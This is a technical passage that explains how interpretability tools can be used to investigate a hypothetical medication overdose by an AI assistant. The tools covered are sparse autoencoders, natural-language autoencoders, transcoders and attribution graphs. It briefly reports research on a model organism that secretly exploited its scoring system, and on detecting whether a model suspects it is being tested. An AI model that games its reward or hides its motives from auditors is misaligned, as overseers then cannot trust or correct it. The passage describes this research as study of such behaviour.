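Part of the reply is that the labels were at fault. In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the steering test but chose the features using labelled examples rather than the automatic labels. The SAE came close to a benchmark method that retrains part of the model, but it still did worse than prompting. This suggests that SAEs contain better features than their automatic labels reveal, which is of limited help to an investigator who has to rely on those labels.

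The other reply is that these tests started from concepts people had already named, while SAEs are meant to help people find concepts nobody had thought of. Marks and colleagues (2025) showed how this can help. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read the labels of the 67 features in a small model that affected the classifier, and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random features left it at 24%. The labels must have been informative for this to work, although the person knew in advance what kind of fault to look for.

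By late 2026 researchers had narrowed their claims for SAEs. Barez and colleagues advise treating SAE features as one approximate way of dividing up the activations rather than as the model's true features, and suggest methods such as probes when the concept is known. In the dosage case, investigators could use an SAE to find candidate concepts such as "teaspoon measures", then train a probe on fresh examples to check whether the activations contained that information.

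### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser describes one activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and applied it to several Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. The software puts the activation into the verbaliser's input in place of one token, and the reconstructor uses only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. If *z* is the description that the verbaliser (AV) writes and AR is the reconstructor, training minimises

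L = average of ‖a − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(a).

The researchers measured success with the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²),

where *ā* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if activations are 0.5 from their mean on average, in squared distance, and the reconstructions are off by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

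The copies could not do this at first, because neither had seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

A description could miss a small part of an activation that has a large effect on the model's answer, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text contains 70% of what matters to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that isolated a part of the model's representation of a concept accounting for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for the same part of a second concept's representation put the second concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. No independent team is known to have repeated this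 experiment.

The training also doesn't reward descriptions for being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false statements, which further training did not reduce. The descriptions usually got the themes right but often got details wrong. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes in the descriptions.

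They could measure this only for claims about the text in front of the model, which anyone can check, and not for claims such as "the model is mixing up its units," which can't be checked that way.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well descriptions of activations separate truth from error. It used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader, which should be a generous test because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbaliser. The reconstructor matched a description to the right activation in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it matched the activation to the true version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The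 result comes from one released autoencoder and a draft paper, but an investigator needs this comparison because the three explanations of the overdose would produce descriptions that differ in a single claim.

Better training can make natural language autoencoders' descriptions more accurate to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

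Some evidence suggests that descriptions capture things that affect the output. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended with "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The other attempts may have failed because the reconstruction was poor or because the plan was stored in other layers or tokens, so a failed edit wouldn't prove that the description was wrong.

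### The model that answered in Russian

While Anthropic was training Opus 4.6, some early checkpoints occasionally answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one transcript, a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The transcripts did not show why the model switched languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the word "vodka" had triggered the model's Russian reply. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the conversation already referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian, not English.

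These descriptions contain many false details, so the researchers checked whether this was a coincidence. They took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In each transcript, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later use, well before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A tool that added random languages would not produce this pattern.

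The model seemed to be checking for signs of a hidden native language even when the prompt gave little reason to suspect one. The researchers guessed that some of its training dialogues were malformed, perhaps because somebody had translated the user's half of a foreign-language dialogue into English and left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English messages in Russian, and to look for clues about when to do so. The researchers later found training data like this.

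The evidence is stronger because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of mistake before they found it, rather than just noticing something suspicious in a large dataset. The finding still doesn't prove that those examples caused every switch. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching stopped. Only Anthropic could easily have done any of this, because it had the weights, the checkpoints and the training data. An outside investigator with only the weights could have made the guess about translated prompts but couldn't have confirmed it.

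### False alarms in a long transcript

Suppose that the dosage conversation is 50,000 tokens long once it includes the clinic's instructions, earlier messages and leaflets. The investigator has a detector for "confusing milligrams with millilitres", which could be a probe, an SAE feature or a search through descriptions, and it fires wrongly on 1% of tokens. All the numbers in this example are invented. The detector will fire wrongly about

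50,000 × 0.01 = 500 times.

If the model confused the units on 20 tokens and the detector caught 18 of them, only 18 of about 518 alarms, or 3.5%, would be real. An investigator who cited one alarm as proof of the confusion would probably be citing a false alarm, even though the detector is right on 99% of tokens where there is no confusion.

A stricter detector, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, would raise about five false alarms. If it still caught the 18 real cases, 78% of its alarms would be correct. But the investigator would have to show that the rate is that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent tokens, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 tokens without a false alarm, and considerably more in practice, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

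The investigator could also decide in advance to examine only a few tokens, such as the 40 around the leaflet's strength and the dose. At a 1% error rate, that would produce 0.4 false alarms on average, with about a one-in-three chance of at least one. Running the detector on similar conversations in which the model gave the right dose would show how often it fires there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a control like this when they searched descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They checked 50 descriptions from each transcript, and their detector flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the detector had probably picked up the subject of the conversation rather than any suspicion by the model.

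Browsing features is riskier than using a fixed detector. If an SAE has 300 active features on each token, a 50,000-token conversation produces 15 million feature activations. Someone who searches the feature labels for anything related to wrong units will almost certainly find something.

Natural language autoencoders have the opposite problem, because describing every activation takes too many tokens. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so covering the whole conversation would take about 25 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything over roughly 10,000 tokens of transcript impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped reveal made-up information that ran through a whole passage, but it hid a secret word that showed up mostly at one point. Averaging could also hide a confusion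 that lasted for a single token.

### Present or used

Suppose a good probe finds the leaflet's wrong strength, 1 mg per mL, in the activation just before "5 mL". That would fit the explanation that the model followed the leaflet, but a reading is only evidence of association, like the evidence from the classifier that predicts refusals. It can show that the information was present at that layer and token, but not that the model used it to choose the dose.

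In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours by ordinary models and edited the prompts to test what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

They then gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a model that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6%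 of the edits that did change the behaviour.

This seems to conflict with the results from the model organism that secretly exploited its scoring system. Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder identified its hidden motive even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help them do so. But those agents had to find information that the model represented internally and did not disclose, and the autoencoder's descriptions could state it directly. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the transcript already contained the facts, and the predictor lacked information about which ones mattered. An overdose case may be closer to this test, since the investigator already has the leaflet.

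Bazzani and Mossing built a test that resembles the wrong leaflet even more closely. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, and then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, another model had to judge from the description whether the mark had misled Qwen. Their improved training raised most of their other scores but not their score on this test. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

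An investigator can answer that question more directly by removing the leaflet and running the model again. Readings still help investigators decide which changes to test, and sometimes they suggest one that nobody would have tried. In another of Anthropic's checks, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer. To check, the researchers traced how much each number contributed to the output. Both numbers contributed, but the earlier 491 contributed more.

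## Tracing one output through an attribution graph

A probe or an SAE can show that the leaflet's strength was present in the model's activations when it chose the dose. An attribution graph estimates how much that information contributed to the answer. It is a diagram for one prompt and one output token, running from the words of the prompt, through features with readable labels, to the token's logit. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the version that later tools build on and tested it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

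Researchers train a more readable imitation of part of the model and draw the graph from that imitation. The graph is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the imitation works the same way.

### Building the replacement model

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, using a set of weights called the attention pattern to determine how much comes from each. The MLP then transforms the numbers at the current token. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, and one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret.

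Researchers therefore train a transcoder to imitate the MLPs. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x*⁽ˡ⁾ for the residual stream that the MLP at layer *l* reads, and *E* and *D* for weights that training sets,

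a⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁾),  ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ D⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾, summing over layers k ≤ l.

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If *y*⁽ˡ⁾ is the MLP's real output and *dᵢ* collects everything that feature *i* writes to later layers, training minimises

Σₗ ‖ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ − y⁽ˡ⁾‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾).

As with an SAE, one term penalises inaccuracy and the other penalises active features. But because tanh levels off, a feature that is already strongly active can grow with almost no increase in the penalty.

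Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Free transcoders exist for some open models. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which documents one copy of a widely used graphing tool, lists sets for models with up to 27 billion parameters. If the clinic's assistant runs on a commercial model, the investigator would need either the developer's own transcoder or the model's weights and the budget to train one.

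The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs and runs attention as usual. A small error at one layer changes the next layer's input, so errors accumulate. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. But they also kept only tokens that it predicted correctly, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes, such as an overdose.

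### Why the match on one prompt proves nothing

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers that rescale the residual stream as it passes through the layers), and freeze both at the recorded values. Then they add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

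The local replacement model now gives exactly the same logits as the original, and it would do so however bad the transcoder was. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one number in an MLP's real output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7. The error term is 3, and 7 + 3 = 10. If the transcoder instead predicts −50, the error term is 60, and the total is still 10. Because the error terms guarantee this match, an expert's testimony that the traced model "reproduced the overdose exactly" is no evidence that the features capture how the original model reached its answer.

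It also doesn't show that the two models respond alike to the same disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but they diverged over the following layers.

### Tracing, pruning and labelling

Freezing makes the rest of the computation linear, so contributions simply add up. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. If source *s* has activation *aₛ*, its edge to target *t* is

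A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where *w* is the total weight of all the routes from *s* to *t* that pass through no other feature. A feature active at 2.0 with a weight of 1.5 contributes 3.0, and the sum of a target's incoming edges is its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node stops there.

The software finds all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free version of the method that handles open models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the edges as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. An expert who calls an edge "exact" should include that condition.

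An attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "36+59=" showed one group of features combining the 6 and the 9 to fix the last digit as 5, while other groups estimated the total. Together, they produced 95. A similar graph might help an investigator tell a misplaced decimal point from a 5 that the model carried over from milligrams, since the first error involves a calculation and the second mostly copying.

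Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It replaces each edge with its absolute value, divides by the total of the edges into the same target, and calls the result *M*. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and the matrix

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. The software ranks nodes by their influence on the output, keeps those that together hold 80% of it by default, and then prunes the edges between them in a similar way. This typically removes nine nodes in ten.

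Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one short prompt to four levels. A threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. PyPI's page gives default thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, after a limit of 7,500 features, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) kept the 4,096 most influential features and then used 80% and 95%. Two experts with the same model and prompt could therefore produce different diagrams without either making a mistake.

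Finally, a person groups similar features into "supernodes" and names each one. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours of expert reading per prompt. The paper's software groups features automatically by how they respond to a few related prompts. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A human analyst had put 21 features into five groups for the same prompt.

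Features in an attribution graph can be mislabeled, as SAE features can. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature that detects "6 plus 9" for one that detects any sum ending in 5, even though anyone can check an addition feature on every possible sum.

### Working out the two scores by hand

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and travels through features rather than coming from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the features and outputs, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

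Suppose the dosage graph contained only four nodes besides the output "5": the "5" in the prescription's "5 mg", a feature labelled "number in the prescription", a feature labelled "say 5", and one error node. The contributions are invented and expressed as percentages of each target's total input.

| Target | From the prescription's "5" | From "number in the prescription" | From "say 5" | From the error node |
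|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Number in the prescription" | 4.0 (100%) | | | |
| "Say 5" | | 3.0 (75%) | | 1.0 (25%) |
| Logit for "5" | | 1.0 (20%) | 3.0 (60%) | 1.0 (20%) |

Four paths lead to the output. Multiplying the shares along each one gives its strength:

- prescription → "number in the prescription" → "say 5" → output: 1.00 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45
- prescription → "number in the prescription" → output: 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20
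- error node → "say 5" → output: 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15
- error node → output: 0.20

The first two start in the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. The other 0.35 starts in the error node.

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1. "Say 5" has a weight of 0.60, its influence on the output, and "number in the prescription" has 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65. The readable shares of their inputs are 80%, 75% and 100%, so the score is

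(1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 1.00) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 1.90 / 2.25 ≈ 0.84.

Completeness is higher because it counts every well-explained step, even on a path that also receives unexplained input. Reporting only the 0.84 would make this graph look better than reporting only the 0.65. The gap can be larger. On one real prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

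If the error node had contributed −1.0 to the logit instead of 1.0, it would have made the overdose less likely, but both scores would be the same because the calculation uses absolute values. Renaming "number in the prescription" as "number in the leaflet" would not change the scores either, although it would change the explanation. Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph cannot show whether the leaflet accounts for all of the 0.35, some of it or none.

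### Imitating the parts and imitating the whole

The original 2025 work also measured reconstruction, or how closely the transcoder's output matches each MLP's output. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model left about 11.5% of the output unexplained, with 88 active features per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features left 21.7% unexplained, with 235 active features per token.

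Later work on open models has had mixed results. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, but both models are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the larger Qwen3-8B, and their method left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32% for the usual method. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Allocating more features to those layers lowered it by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features in the middle layers, so a graph may be least complete in the layers that most interest an investigator.

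Developers train transcoders for good reconstruction because it is supposed to lead to good replacement, meaning that the whole model still behaves the same with the transcoder in place. When Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly, the results were unstable. Zhuo and colleagues found that their better reconstruction brought higher replacement and completeness scores, but they compared transcoders with other transcoders.

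In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with the model's own neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. On Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction to their combined output. This replacement matched the original model's next-token predictions better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLPs' output much less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what a transcoder learns improves its imitation of the MLPs without affecting what the model writes. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from one family of public transcoders, but not lower than graphs from another. An expert who cites "replacement" therefore needs to say which measure was used.

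They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, such features were rare in early layers but accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activity in late ones. When they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting values, most features that appeared both times were neuron copies. The features tied to addition in a Llama model were also mostly neuron copies, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

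For an investigator, this makes a path through neuron copies easier to defend, because anyone can find the same neurons in the original model. A path through other features needs more support, starting with evidence from a second transcoder. The other features can still be useful. Those in the transcoders were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases, which neurons hardly ever did. A unit such as "per mL" might be one of these phrases.

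The study covered models without post-training and mostly used separate transcoders for each layer. In its preliminary check on two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least, which suggests that the long connections may not be faithful to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed the city's chain into early features. The shorter graph was easier to read, but it left out this interaction, which the original model may use.

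### What frozen attention hides

Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the text after "(B)" in a list and was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention.

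The same gap could matter in the dosage case. Suppose the software had fetched leaflets for both strengths of the medicine. A graph might show a strong path from "1 mg per mL" to the "5", which would support the wrong-leaflet explanation. It would not show why the model used that leaflet instead of the other, and that may be the fault the developer has to fix. Newer tools are meant to trace this step too. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, links to one that adds attention to the circuit.

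An attribution graph also leaves out features that stayed inactive. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When the model makes something up about a person, part of the explanation is that these features were off. Similarly, an assistant could fail to stop and compare the leaflet with the prescription because a feature that would have made it stop was inactive. The investigator can look for that feature by tracing a similar prompt on which the assistant did stop and comparing the two graphs.

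### Long transcripts

Most published graphs explain prompts of a sentence or two. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input. The table of edges between features grows with the square of that length. At Haiku's average of 235 features per token, the 50,000-token dosage conversation would have 11.75 million active features. A full table of the edges between them, at 4 bytes each, would take about 550 terabytes.

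The software gets round this by starting from the output and expanding only the most influential nodes. A limit of 7,500 features would cover less than 0.1% of those active in this conversation. The covered features may well be the ones that matter, but the unexplored ones count as errors in the scores, which tends to lower the scores for long inputs.

Long agent transcripts are also hard to trace because each graph explains only one token. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then deletes a file, the graph for the deletion command may end at a sentence in that reasoning, which is now part of the input. The investigator then needs more graphs for the words that mattered in that sentence, and may have to repeat this for earlier sentences. Graphing all 2,000 tokens at two hours each would take 4,000 hours. Investigators will need a faster way to choose which tokens to graph, such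 as resampling from different points in the transcript to see where the harmful action becomes likely.

Transcoders can also fail on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. They could not find the source of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Agents often read logs, code and damaged documents, which may cause a similar problem if the transcoder's training data contained little of them.

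### Reporting one graph in the dosage case

An investigator first has to choose which output token to trace. In the invented example from the first section, the model gave "0" a probability of about 95.3% and "5" the rest, but the software happened to draw "5" for the patient. By default, circuit-tracer traces the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%, so it would trace only "0", and the graph would explain the right answer. The investigator has to select "5" by hand to trace the error. Even then, the graph explains why the logit for "5" was as high as 3.0, but not why the software drew it.

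Tracing the difference between the two logits is better still, and circuit-tracer allows this. Much of what raises "5" probably raises every digit, because the model predicts that a number comes next. Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar pattern when they traced how Qwen models choose between "a" and "an". The features for the coming noun carried only a small part of the influence, and the researchers think much of the rest came from features that raise the logits of both words.

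The graph should then come with enough figures for a reader to judge it. All the numbers below are invented.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Output traced | Logit for "5" minus logit for "0", at the first token of the dose |
| Transcoder | Cross-layer, 10 million features; without error terms or frozen values, the replacement model gives "5" a 2% probability, against 5% in the original |
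| Scores before pruning | Replacement 0.58, completeness 0.79 |
| Influence from error nodes | 42%, half of it from error nodes on the leaflet's tokens |
| Pruning | Limit of 7,500 features; 80% of node influence and 98% of edge influence; 61 nodes left |
| Scores after pruning | Replacement 0.37, completeness 0.66 |
| Labelled part | 14 features in three groups; replacement 0.22, completeness 0.51 |
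| Second transcoder | 9 of the 14 features reappeared |

The three pairs of scores describe the same answer, and they fall because everything the analyst removes counts as unexplained. The diagram in the report will show the 14 labelled features, so its caption should give their scores. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas example, the replacement score was 0.53 for the 458 features that the software grouped, but only 0.30 for the analyst's 21 features.

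From these numbers, the investigator could report that a readable path runs from the prescription's "5" to the answer, and that the labelled features account for 22% of the traced influence. The numbers don't show that the model copied the 5 from the prescription, because the error nodes on the leaflet's tokens account for 21% of the influence, and the wrong leaflet could also explain the overdose. To decide between the two explanations, the investigator would have to test the path by changing its features in the original model.

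The investigator should also hand over the unpruned graph file and the transcoder, so that another expert can apply other pruning thresholds and see whether the path from the prescription is still the strongest.

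## Accounting for causes the trace does not isolate

In the dosage case, the labelled features accounted for only 22% of the traced influence on the overdose, and the wrong leaflet remained a rival explanation. But the model may have both followed the leaflet and carried the 5 over from milligrams, with many smaller influences adding to the result.

### Two paths to the same overdose

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways parts of a model combine as three kinds of "gate". In an OR gate, either input is enough to produce the effect. An AND gate needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate sums them.

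Suppose a model nearly always writes an overdose, with a logit of 6.0 for "5" and 3.0 for "0" (all numbers are invented). One path from the leaflet and another from the prescription's "5 mg" lead to a "say 5" feature. When fully active, this feature raises the logit for "5" from 1.0 to 6.0. The table gives the probability of "5" when the investigator removes one path or both.

| Paths left running | OR: either is enough | AND: both are needed | ADDER: each adds 2.5 |
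|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Leaflet only | 95% | 12% | 62% |
| Prescription only | 95% | 12% | 62% |
| Neither | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the OR column, removing either the leaflet path or the prescription path alone changes nothing, but removing both nearly ends the overdoses. An investigator who tested the paths one at a time would wrongly clear both. In the AND column, each path seems to account for the whole effect. Saying that the leaflet caused half of the effect makes sense only in the ADDER column, where the losses in the logit from removing each path alone add up to 5.0. Those losses add up to 0 in the OR column and 10.0 in the AND column.

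Chen and colleagues show that noising and denoising can miss different inputs. Noising starts from the original run and disrupts one component at a time. It finds AND and ADDER inputs but can miss OR inputs. Denoising starts from a disrupted run and restores one component at a time. It finds OR and ADDER inputs but can miss AND inputs. In the table, restoring the leaflet path alone raises the OR model from 12% to 95% and leaves the AND model unchanged. An investigator who runs both tests can distinguish the three columns.

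An attribution graph could show two equal edges into "say 5" in all three cases. Shi and colleagues point out that the calculation behind an edge between transcoder features assumes that the target feature is active and leaves out its threshold, so the edge doesn't establish that the source made the target active.

Programs that search for the smallest set of components that preserves an output have a related problem, because they need only one of the paths into each OR gate. Two experts could run such programs on the same overdose and get different circuits that both reproduce the error, one running through the leaflet and the other through the prescription.

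Testing combinations would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 14 labelled features in the dosage graph form 91 pairs and 16,384 possible subsets. Testing all of these is manageable, but testing every combination of thousands of features is not. Components that look unimportant individually can also matter together. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues that splits a small language model's weights into parts and trains the split with the aim that any combination of the unimportant parts can be removed safely. A deliberate search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

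Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 small has backup attention heads, which normally did little to supply the right name in a sentence but took over when the researchers disabled the heads that did. If the prescription path in the dosage model were such a backup, it would be idle during the patient's conversation and become active only when the investigator removed the leaflet path. The overdose rate would stay at 95%, as in the OR column, even though the leaflet path alone had produced this patient's answer. The investigator could detect this by checking whether the prescription path was active in the original run. If the investigator removed the leaflet path while holding everything else at its recorded value, the backup could not take over, and the rate would fall to 12%.

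These differences also affect the repair. If either path alone can cause the error, the developer has to fix both, but if the error needs both paths, fixing one is enough to prevent it.

### What the reconstruction errors contain

Some causes may lie in the part of the computation that an SAE or transcoder fails to reproduce. An investigator could reasonably ignore that part if it were random noise. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested whether a linear formula could predict an SAE's error from the original activation. The formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, averaged over the individual numbers in the activation. A separate formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared size. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

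The errors are therefore partly systematic, but that doesn't make them interpretable. Engels and colleagues model them as a mixture of features the SAE has not learned, dense information that a few features cannot describe, and distortions the SAE adds. Rarely active features may be especially likely to end up in the errors. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which some features were much more common than others, the SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those recovered were among the most common.

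A larger SAE may not remove the problem. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317.

This gives about 31% for an SAE with 16,384 features and 22% for one with a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is an extrapolation, and better methods might get below it.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched for inputs that made SAEs and transcoders differ most from GPT-2. The gap grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. Ordinary text should produce smaller gaps than inputs chosen to maximize them, but an average error rate measured on ordinary text gives little assurance about an unusual prompt.

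### A readable circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which described the repaired profession classifier, also shows how much a readable explanation can leave out. It examines how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. In one task, the model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". Marks, Rager and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, estimated how much each SAE feature and error node affected the choice of verb, and kept those whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold.

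They scored the resulting circuit by its faithfulness,

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where *m* measures the model's preference for one form of the verb over the other. *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value, and ∅ is the model with everything fixed at its average. If the full model's preference were 3.0, the circuit's 0.63 and the fully averaged model's 0 (invented numbers), F would be 0.21.

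That score is for the circuit they explained in detail, which had only 86 nodes because they set a high threshold so that people could label every node. The nodes showed a plausible mechanism, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause. But about four fifths of the preference depended on parts of the model outside the circuit, and the circuit included error nodes. The score was low even for this method, whose circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance on average across four agreement tasks.

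The researchers also deleted the error nodes in tests covering all four tasks. The SAE errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but deleting those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well even a large circuit could perform. Deleting the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Removing just a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even with all the error nodes in place. The readable features and the SAE errors both seem to have been necessary, as in the AND column above. If so, no percentage split between them would be correct.

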